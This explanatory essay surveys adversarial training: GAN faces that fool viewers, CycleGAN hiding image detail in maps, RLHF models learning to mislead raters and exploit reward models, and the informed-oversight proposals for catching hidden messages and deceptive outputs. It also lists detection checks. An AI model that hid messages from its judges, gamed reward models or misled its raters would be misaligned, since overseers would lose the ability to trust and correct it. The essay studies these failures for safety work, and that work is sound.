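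People are unusually good at reading faces, so faces are a demanding test of whether a GAN's output can pass a human viewer. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 people to classify 128 faces each as real or generated by StyleGAN2. Their average accuracy was 48.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Another 219 people received training and feedback and scored 59.0%. A third group of 223 rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones on average. Smiling does not explain the difference, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, because more of the real faces were smiling.

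*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with the newer StyleGAN3. In one experiment, viewers saw a photograph and a generated face side by side and were asked which was generated. Typical viewers chose correctly only 42% of the time. A score reliably below 50% means that viewers respond to some difference between the two kinds of face but take it as a sign of the wrong kind. "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 54%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

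The difference may be that generated faces are too average. In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn, White and colleagues found that neural networks trained to identify people placed generated faces closer to the centre of the range of human faces than real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call such central faces artificial, but other viewers were not. Many real people have average faces, so the flaw is in the collection, which has too few unusual faces, rather than in any single picture. As with mode collapse, this is hard to notice when judging one picture at a time.

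Even the people who used this cue gained little from it. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 36 super-recognisers scored 57.3% on 200 images, while the 89 other participants scored 50.7% and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy, but pooling the other participants' answers did not. Gray and colleagues had excluded faces with obvious visual flaws, as Gilbert (2026) notes in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, and faces with hats or glasses. The scores therefore apply to a generator's better outputs, which a fraudster would presumably also select.

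To test whether viewers can learn to do better, Gray and colleagues gave new participants about five minutes of training, which pointed out flaws such as a "middle tooth" or an odd hairline and included feedback on ten practice faces. When faces appeared one at a time, trained typical viewers flagged 51% of the generated ones, compared with 31% for untrained viewers. But they also flagged about as many of the real photographs, so they were still guessing. Trained super-recognisers flagged 64% and beat chance. In an earlier study that Gray and colleagues describe, groups given three different kinds of training each scored about 60%, against 51% with no training, but the difference was not statistically significant. This sort of training depends on visible flaws, so it will probably help less as generators improve.

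Some recent studies have found people better at detecting generated faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each, half of them generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants scored 65.5% on average, and those who reported relying on the smoothness of the skin did better. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, also found about 65% accuracy, using grey faces cropped to remove the hair. But their photographs came from a research database and their generated faces from a website, so participants may partly have been responding to other differences between the two collections.

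It is unclear how much adversarial training itself contributes to the difficulty. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a test in which 169 people scored 58.4% and rated diffusion faces as less realistic than GAN faces, which suggests that a discriminator may help faces pass as real. But viewers in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* identified only 20% of the faces ChatGPT had made, so a generator evidently does not need a GAN's training to fool people.

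Software can find differences in many generated faces that people miss. A detector in *Deepfake face detection using hybrid bag-of-visual-words and multi-CNN feature fusion* correctly classified 99.12% of the images in a large set of real, GAN and diffusion faces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* explains that such programs often look for asymmetries in the face or for differences in the image's frequency spectrum, which records how much fine and coarse detail it contains. The 99% accuracy may not carry over to a new generator. *ADRD*, a paper on detecting diffusion images, calls detection "relatively easy" when the detector has trained on the generator it is tested on.

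### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, provides the clearest example of hidden information. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. One discriminator checks whether F's maps look like real maps, and a second does the same for G's photographs. A further term, the cycle-consistency loss, compares each original with what comes back after both translations:

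‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The hope was that F would have to put the meaningful content of the photograph into the map, so that G could recover it.

The photographs that G reconstructed from F's maps were suspiciously accurate. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F's map was solid grey in that spot, yet G restored the dots exactly. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of F's maps, areas that had looked empty showed a fine texture. A real map treated the same way did not show this texture.

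They then tested whether this texture carried the missing details. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, changed G's photograph nearly as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect, even though it altered the map at the scale people read it. In another test, they edited a tree into a photograph at two places, recorded how each tree changed F's map, and added both changes to the original map. G produced a photograph with both trees.

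The losses explain why the networks learned to do this. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because maps leave out details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. If F drew those details visibly, the discriminator would reject the map, and if F left them out, G could not restore them. Hiding them in faint texture satisfies both losses. A 256-by-256 image has plenty of room for them, since one hidden bit in each colour value adds up to about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

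Steganography means hiding information in an output so that an observer does not notice it, and safety researchers have raised it as an objection to training systems to imitate people. CycleGAN learned to do this without being rewarded for secrecy. F and G were both trained to reduce the cycle loss, so F learned to hide information in its maps and G learned to read it. Chu and colleagues could alter almost any map invisibly so that G would produce a photograph of their choice. The alteration they needed became smaller as training went on, because F's use of faint signals had made G more sensitive to them.

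Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map image, where F could store the leftover information openly. *StegoGAN* (2024) lists later remedies. One requires the translation to withstand small changes to its input, which makes a faint code less useful. Another replaces exact reconstruction with a contrastive loss, which requires only that matching parts of the two images resemble each other more than unrelated parts do.

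### Reward models as frozen judges

Language models learn from a judge too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's ratings of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Unlike a discriminator, the reward model usually stays frozen or is rarely updated, so the language model can go to an extreme, like the generator that ended up producing only B. A GAN's generator cannot do better once its output matches the real data, but a language model trained on a reward model's scores has no such target, and its score can keep rising as its answers move further from anything people rated. Training past the point where a higher score means a better answer is called over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

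The flaws in outputs trained to pass a judge are often easy to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a summariser whose barely readable text scored highly on a standard automatic measure, and a chatbot that learned from a reward model to write longer but worse answers. A developer who reads a few samples will notice both problems.

Fabricated references are harder to catch. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) distinguishes an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced, and observes that "checking is the expensive step that preference pipelines skip". This is another case of the receipt problem, where feature a is whether the answer includes a citation and feature b is whether the cited work exists.

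### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on a reward model's scores would make it mislead people as well. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run their own tests. For each task, the raters judged the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

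For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how their raters checked programs.

| Task and training reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
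|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, while the share that were correct barely changed. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after RLHF. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and tended to pass the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, and more of their answers were right.

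They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on the RLHF models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* attributes such a result to the probe failing to carry over to a new task, and warns against concluding that the model has no internal signal.

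Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later tried to build on the study and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. The language model received only the first 480 or so tokens of the story. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% did not contain enough to answer the question. The language model therefore seldom had enough information to determine the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it.

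Fluri and colleagues then used a newer language model, had it reason step by step, and gave both models the full story. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they again left out or shortened the stories, accuracy fell to little better than guessing. Even then, they did not see reward rise while accuracy fell, so the original pattern may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the experiments with human raters or the programming task, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues defended limiting the reward model's information as a realistic part of the design, but their paper does not mention this limit.

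The two studies are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A reward model that never receives the story is a judge with no access to feature b, and the language model learned to be persuasive because nothing else was rewarded. Once the judge could check answers against the story, being right became the easier way to score well. The original raters had the story, but to read 5,000 tokens in three minutes they would have needed to read over 1,200 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed. The original study is therefore decent evidence of what happens when judges cannot check answers, but a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation. Fluri and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that misleading behaviour has already occurred in products whose developers optimised for users' feedback.

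### Why a helper that supplies the training signal is most at risk

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, generalises the problem. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use other models to help train or check it. The report calls these models helpers and assumes that each has weaknesses an opponent could exploit, as all current systems of any complexity seem to. Whether the main system exploits a helper then depends on its ability to do so and how much it stands to gain. FAR.AI gives the following ratings, which it describes as subjective.

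| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Training with AI help for the overseer, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation extended by letting a model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools used only for evaluation | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

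The incentive to exploit a judge's weaknesses is highest when the judge's verdict is the training signal, because training then rewards exploiting any weakness that raises the score. The main system doesn't need to intend to cheat, since gradient descent reinforces outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward model as readily as outputs that are actually better.

An obvious response is to keep training the judge. Wang and colleagues did this with the discriminator that scored their image generator, and for language models it means collecting new human ratings of the current model's answers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says this helps but describes two ways it could fail. The main system may find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them, or it may learn to trick the people who supply the corrections.

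Auditing tools are safer because the main system gets no reward for fooling them. But a developer who stops a training run or changes its settings after a bad audit is still selecting, to some degree, for systems that pass. Researchers overfit to a test set in the same way when they choose between models by their test scores.

The replication by Fluri and colleagues suggests that a strong incentive to score well becomes an incentive to exploit the judge only when exploiting it is easier than doing the task. Their language model had as much incentive to fool its reward model as Wen's did, but once it was given the whole story, it could gain more by answering correctly. The danger should therefore be greatest on tasks that are hard for the main system to do and hard for the judge to check.

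### Checks to run on a trained system

A developer can start by training a new judge after the main system is finished, using the system's outputs and real examples that were not used to train it. If the new judge's accuracy on further unseen examples is near 50%, it has found no difference between the two. The new judge should have information that the original lacked. If neither judge of receipts can add, for example, the second will miss the same errors as the first. Where the original judge was a reward model, the new one could be given the source document or the ability to run the code. A new judge can nearly always tell a GAN's images from real ones, so high accuracy is only a reason to find out which features the judge uses and whether they matter. If the developer then trains the system against this judge, a later check will need another one.

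Evaluators can directly measure some features that the judge ignores. For faces, these include the frequency spectrum and how closely the faces cluster around the average. For text, a program can look up whether each cited work exists. Wen and colleagues counted the helper functions in each program and the separate paths through it, and showed that faulty programs had become harder to read. It is best to take the same measurements before training, since a feature that drifts while the judge's score rises may be one the judge ignores. This method only covers features that somebody has thought to measure.

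A developer can look for hidden signals by changing an output in ways that should not matter and checking whether anything that depends on it changes. Chu and colleagues used faint noise and JPEG compression, and the collapse of the reconstructed photograph revealed the code. With text, a different model can paraphrase a message before the next system reads it. If that system then does much worse even though the meaning is intact, the exact wording was probably carrying extra information. This test would miss a code that survives rewording, and paraphrasing messages during training could lead the systems to develop one.

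Developers can check most directly whether people are being misled by using tasks with known answers. They mix these in among ordinary tasks, have people judge the answers under the usual time limits, and record how many of the wrong answers people approve before and after training. A rise in approval without a rise in correctness is a warning sign. Wen and colleagues compared approval rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that a change in the difficulty of the remaining errors would not distort the result. The test needs a fair number of errors. With 100 wrong answers from each version and approval near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 24-point rise on the story questions but not a 10-point rise.

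## Training a system to imitate people by fooling a judge

In 2015 and 2016, Paul Christiano, Jessica Taylor and other alignment researchers discussed using a GAN-like game to make AI systems safe. A system would learn to answer questions so that a discriminator could not tell its answers from a person's. If the imitation were good enough, the system would be roughly as safe as the person it imitated, and nobody would have to write down what safe behaviour is. But the system only has to match people in the ways the discriminator can detect, and much of the discussion was about differences the discriminator could not detect.

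### An imitator and a distinguisher

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry on Arbital, a website about alignment ideas, describes the basic version. People answer a set of questions, and an imitator learns to answer the same kind of question. The discriminator, here called a "distinguisher", receives a question with one answer, and the imitator scores points when the distinguisher misidentifies who wrote the answer.

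This approach is appealing partly because some failures are easy to detect. Suppose the person always solves the Sudoku puzzles in the question set and the imitator cannot. The distinguisher can check a solution in a minute, even though finding one may take an hour, so it catches the imitator and the developer learns that the imitation is poor. Arbital adds that whenever there is an efficient way to imitate the person, the imitator can score well by using it.

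The main difficulty is that an imitator may differ from people in important ways that are hard to see. Asked for a photograph of a drawing of a cat, an imitator might send one with a message hidden in the pixels, which a person would not do. The judge cannot penalise a message it cannot detect. About a year later, CycleGAN was found to hide photographs in the images it generated, which showed that networks can learn such codes without any reward for secrecy. Plagiarism is hard to penalise for the same reason, since an essay copied from an obscure book looks original to any judge who has not read the book.

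### The informed oversight problem

Christiano stated the difficulty in a form that covers any training signal from an overseer. Agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. Overseer B gives y a score, B(x, y), and training searches for the version of A with the highest expected score. Let U(x, y) be how good the output really is by B's own standards. Training then pushes A towards good outputs if, for every y that A might produce,

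expected B(x, y), given all that A knows = expected U(x, y), given all that A knows

If A knows something about y that B does not, the two sides can differ, and A will do better by producing whatever B overrates. Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that this can happen even when B is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B never had. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and A finds one but hands in only some of the cells. B can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, so B cannot tell whether A's cells belong to any solution.

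A comment on the entry distinguishes the Sudoku case from the cat picture. In the Sudoku case, A can prove that its answer is good by showing the remaining cells, so B only needs to reward it for doing so. With the cat picture, A could show that a picture is bad by revealing the message, but there is no short way to show that a picture contains no message. The overseer therefore needs a way to get arguments *against* an output, and A is best placed to give them but has the least incentive to do so.

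### Meeting halfway

Imitating a person can also be harder than doing the task. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player cannot learn to do. The discriminator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. The AI player then spends its training trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the person.

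Christiano's remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to imitate the system too. The three players are Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system; and Eva, the discriminator. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as well as he can while still always completing the task. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars, so Eva would have to find another way to tell the two apart.

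Arthur can then learn anything in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. The game fails only if Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one that Arthur cannot manage and one that Hugh cannot. The intersection may be much weaker than either player's own abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving. Christiano therefore expected to need a further process in which people use AI assistants to give better demonstrations, so that imitation would not be limited to what people can do unaided.

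The argument for safety is that neither AI system is trained to bring about any result in the outside world. Eva is trained to guess correctly and Arthur to make Eva guess wrongly, so Hugh does all the planning about how to do the task. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, and if Eva can recognise catastrophic actions, those actions will reveal that Arthur took them. This last step assumes that Eva can detect the relevant features of an action, which the informed oversight problem gives reason to doubt. Meeting halfway makes more tasks learnable, but it does not help with hidden messages. Arthur's pictures might contain them even though Hugh's do not, because Eva cannot tell the difference.

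It also requires Hugh to understand how Eva decides. Hugh might read the coefficients of a linear discriminator, but understanding a neural network would take explanations or a lot of trial and error.

### Giving the judge more information

Arbital's *Imitation and justification* proposes having the person explain each answer and training the system to imitate both the answer and the explanation. A Go player might say which groups of stones are dead. The system produces a move with a justification. Only the move is used, but the discriminator sees both and can give a low score to a complicated move that serves no purpose a human would claim. This should solve the partial Sudoku, where the justification is the rest of the grid. It would not stop plagiarism, because an imitator can produce a human-sounding account of how it wrote a copied essay. Christiano also considered adding a second system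 to criticise the justification. Both systems would be trained to argue as a person in their place would, rather than to win, as in debate, so the critic would find the book that was copied only about as often as a person would.

Showing the discriminator a full trace of the imitator's computation would reveal any copying, but Taylor pointed out that it would also make the discriminator's task trivial. The discriminator could identify the imitator's answers by checking whether the trace leads to them, so the imitator would lose every round, however good its answers were.

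Taylor's solution adds two more systems, an adviser and a misinformer. Both know who wrote the answer and can see inside the imitator. The adviser tries to help the discriminator guess correctly and the misinformer tries to make it guess wrongly, but the discriminator does not know which is which. If the imitator copied a passage, the adviser can name the book and page. The discriminator can check the reference itself, so the misinformer cannot explain it away.

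The weakness is that the adviser can also show the judge the full trace whenever the imitator wrote the answer. To keep the game fair, the misinformer must be able to fake an equally convincing trace when a person wrote the answer. To do this, it must work backwards from the answer to random choices that would have led the imitator to write it, which is possible only if the imitator's computation can be reversed in this way.

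Suppose the question asks for a number that is the product of two large, randomly chosen primes, as used in cryptography. A person picks two primes with a computer and multiplies them, and the imitator does the same, so its imitation is perfect. The adviser can show the two primes when the imitator wrote the number. To show them when the person wrote it, the misinformer would have to factor the number, which is infeasible if the primes are large enough. The discriminator therefore guesses correctly every time, and training pushes the imitator away from a good method.

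In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposed making up for rare detection with heavy punishment, a principle he takes from Jeremy Bentham. Suppose a library has a million books and the overseer compares each essay with ten of them chosen at random. The overseer then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching an essay copied from one of the books. If an uncaught copy earns a reward of 1, a penalty above 99,999 for a caught copy makes copying lose on average.

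This works for an agent that understands the rules and calculates the expected penalty, which Saunders assumes. It works badly for one that learns only from rewards it has received. If such an agent copied 10,000 essays during training, it would have a 90% chance of never being caught, in which case it would learn that copying is rewarded. If it was caught, the enormous penalty would probably disrupt training. Saunders also identifies side effects for an agent that is unsure what counts as forbidden. It might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare to reduce the risk of accidentally repeating somebody's analysis. It might also prefer outputs whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect.

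In Saunders, *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the overseer remembers what it has learned. An agent that presents a deceptive output and explains the deception is rewarded for both, but only once, because the overseer then recognises the trick and marks it down. Since each output is a separate episode, the agent gains nothing by saving its explanation for later. Unlike a scheme based on justifications, this one rewards arguments against an output. But Saunders concedes that rewarding each kind of explanation only once makes the skill hard to learn, that an agent may be able to deceive before it can explain, and that some deceptions may have no explanation that generalises to other cases. *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* sketches a small experiment for studying the problem. The agent gives the overseer a copy of its own predictive network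 as an explanation and chooses how much noise to add to it. The amount of noise serves as a measure of the agent's honesty.

### Scoring the probability of the human answer

Another approach removes the judge. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer the person wrote. Arbital calls this "retrodiction", because the system must show afterwards that the real answer was likely.

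Retrodiction penalizes hidden messages even if nobody can find them. Suppose an imitator is perfect except that it gives a share s of its probability to pictures with messages, which people never send. Its score on every human picture then falls by −ln(1 − s), or 0.69 if s is one half. The slope for the hidden feature is therefore never zero, as it was with the discriminator that could not add up receipts. A random draw from the imitator's stated probabilities picks the picture to send, so the imitator has no other opportunity to insert a message.

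However, an efficient imitator may have no efficient way to calculate these probabilities. For example, it is easy to produce the product of two large primes, but hard to recognise such a number without knowing its factors. A retrodicting imitator would probably spread its probability over all numbers of about the right size, so few of its answers would be products of two large primes. Arbital also notes that the score does not show how good the imitator is in absolute terms. A log-probability of −20 could mean that the imitator is poor or that people's answers vary a great deal, whereas a failed Sudoku is a much clearer sign of poor performance.

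Most language models learn by a form of retrodiction. They write an answer one token at a time and give a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36 and a score of −1.02, the natural logarithm of 0.36. This calculation is exact, every token contributes to the gradient, and the model doesn't have to be kept in balance with a second network.

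A discriminator gives the model much less to learn from. It typically gives one score to a finished text, and its gradient cannot pass back to the model as it does with images, because a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The developer has to treat the score as a reward and use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone (2026)* mentions attempts to apply adversarial imitation to recurrent networks and small language models between 2018 and 2021, but next-word prediction remained the standard way to train a model on human text.

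### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In robotics, the equivalent of next-word prediction is called behavioural cloning. The system learns which action an expert took in each recorded situation. Errors compound because a small mistake puts the system in a situation the expert never encountered, where it is more likely to make another. If each step carries a 1% risk of straying from familiar situations, the system has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without straying.

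Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned the imitation game into a working algorithm that avoids this problem, because the imitator practises in the situations that its own actions lead to. It needs a set of recorded expert runs and an environment in which to practise. The imitator is a "policy", a network that chooses an action a in each situation s. Each round has three steps:

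1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its situations and actions.
2. Update the discriminator with a gradient step so that it better separates the policy's situation-action pairs from the expert's.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so that its runs contain more pairs that the discriminator takes for the expert's, while limiting how much the policy can change in one step.

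With D(s, a) as the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, the discriminator increases and the policy decreases

average of ln D(s, a) over expert runs + average of ln(1 − D(s, a)) over the policy's runs − λH

H measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how strongly training encourages this randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in nearly all their experiments. Without the λH term, the objective is the GAN value function applied to behaviour instead of images. Against an ideal discriminator, the policy then minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution of its own situation-action pairs and the expert's.

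Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%, the method almost always reached at least 70% on the harder tasks. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Behavioural cloning needed less data on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. The adversarial method needed few expert runs but a lot of practice, about as much as training the expert had taken.

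These results support the algorithm more than the safety proposal. The experts were programs, and the discriminator received the simulator's own description of each situation and action, so little of a policy's behavior could be hidden from it. Each task also had a known true score, so Ho and Ermon could measure the quality of the imitation without relying on the discriminator.

### Discriminators for language models

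Next-word prediction shares the weakness of behavioural cloning. During training the model continues text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. It also trains only on good examples, so it never learns which of its own outputs to avoid. Since 2025, several groups have therefore returned to discriminators for the later stages of training.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a "teacher" they could observe only through its written answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that scores a whole answer. Its loss is −ln σ(teacher's score − student's score), where σ converts the difference to a probability, so it learns to score the teacher's answer higher. The student writes eight answers to each prompt,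 and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Both models first go through one pass of ordinary training on the teacher's answers.

GPT-4o then graded the finished students against its own reference answers, where a score of 50 meant equal quality. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain imitation and 52.1 after adversarial training, while the teacher scored 51.7. Human raters also usually preferred the adversarially trained students. But the adversarially trained 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher's. A discriminator that forced a close match would have removed such an obvious difference, and the extra length may have raised the student's score. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began exploiting it after about 300 updates, with answers of up to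 1,300 tokens. Continuing to train the discriminator prevented this collapse, though the student's answers still did not match the teacher's.

Christiano warned in 2015 that a discriminator trained only against the imitator's latest strategy could cycle, and suggested training it on all the strategies so far. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a limited version of this idea, in which half of the student answers used to train the discriminator came from a pool of recent ones. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student currently does the reverse. An ideal discriminator trained on only the latest answers scores A higher than B by ln 16, or 2.77. If the pool contains equal numbers of A and B, the gap falls to 2.01, so one unusual batch has less effect on the reward.

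In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once with the pool, compared with six times without it. Average grades from three different models were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with the method of Ye and colleagues. For one of the two students, the earlier method scored 42.6 with one of these graders, barely above the 42.5 for plain imitation.

A trained opponent may not be needed. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the student's answers once, before training, then trained it to prefer the teacher's answers to those. This method matched or beat the adversarial one in 15 of 16 comparisons and was ten times faster. They suggest that the student's flaws persist through training, so its initial answers show most of what training needs to correct. Ma and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

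*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tests the Sudoku argument more directly by training one model both to answer questions and to act as the critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, reasons, and then picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The model can reason at length before answering, but it learns only from expert answers, with no examples of reasoning and no program to check its results. The table compares this method with plain imitation and with training that uses a program to check answers.

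| Task and model size | Plain imitation | Co-trained critic | Answer-checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine four numbers to make 24, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics problems, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

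The number puzzle is like Sudoku in that an answer takes some search to find but only a moment to check. The critic did nearly as well as the checking program on this puzzle. On mathematics problems, where checking can be as hard as solving, the gap for the same size of model was about three times as large. Old answers mattered here too, since the smaller model scored 35.4% without its store of them, no better than plain imitation.

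*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate people rather than another model, and kept the checking program. An answer that passes the check is rewarded with the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it, and an answer that fails gets zero. When the task was repairing faulty programs, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and its repairs were small, like those of human programmers. Training on the check alone also raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, the model trained on the check alone learned to exploit the flaw. With the discriminator added, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model rarely exploited the flaw.

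They also tried the discriminator without the check, the setup closest to the proposal of 2015 and 2016. The model's repairs became small and human-looking, but no more of them worked than before. The discriminator had learned to recognize what a human repair looks like, but not to tell whether a repair fixes the program.

A discriminator may also rely on superficial differences such as wording or formatting, so some developers limit its input. Damani and colleagues gave theirs summaries of stories instead of the full text. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limited theirs to eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. A developer can read from the coefficients what the discriminator rewards, much as Christiano imagined Hugh doing, but the discriminator cannot detect differences outside those features. The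 trained model's answers beat the original model's in 79.0% of decided comparisons after plain imitation and in 85.8% after the researchers added adversarial training.

### Hidden reasoning and the return of the judge

Next-word prediction removed the judge, and with it the incentive to match people only in the ways a judge checks. Reinforcement learning brings the judge back, and a judge is harder to avoid when models reason before answering. Calculating how likely such a model is to give a person's answer requires adding up the probabilities over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Cai and colleagues chose a critic because this sum is far too large to compute. Arbital identified the same computational problem in retrodiction, and it now affects a common kind of language model.

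The judge in these methods often has less information than the model. Cai and colleagues show the critic only the final answers, and Damani and colleagues remove the model's reasoning before the discriminator sees a repair. Removing it is convenient for the reason behind Taylor's objection to full traces. The human repairs come without written reasoning, so any visible reasoning would immediately identify the model. But the model may then have evidence that its answer is wrong or copied, and the judge cannot see that evidence.

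*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes one way to let a critic read the reasoning. The method labels reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, whether the expert or the model wrote it, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The critic therefore cannot succeed just by recognising the model's style. The method requires experts to write out their reasoning, and it still labels faulty reasoning as good if it reaches the right answer.

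Developers usually also penalise a model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which preserves some of the protection of next-word prediction. That protection can be slight, because the penalty can be given little weight. Ye and colleagues multiply it by 0.001. Hiding a 100-bit message in otherwise random word choices would move the model about 69 nats from the reference copy, so the penalty would be at most 0.07, while rewards for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The model would still need to gain something from sending the message, but the gain would not have to be large.

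## Training a classifier to withstand altered inputs

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Most research on them has focused on image classifiers, because a computer can search small pixel changes quickly. After more than ten years of work, the best classifiers still fail on about a quarter of the pictures in the most popular test.

### Finding the worst permitted change

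The designer first decides which changes an attacker may make. Write S for this set, δ for a change, y for the correct label and L for the loss. Mądry and colleagues look for the parameters θ that

minimise the average, over training examples, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ in S

After the inner search finds a damaging change to each input, the outer update takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered inputs with their original labels. The update treats each altered input as fixed, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

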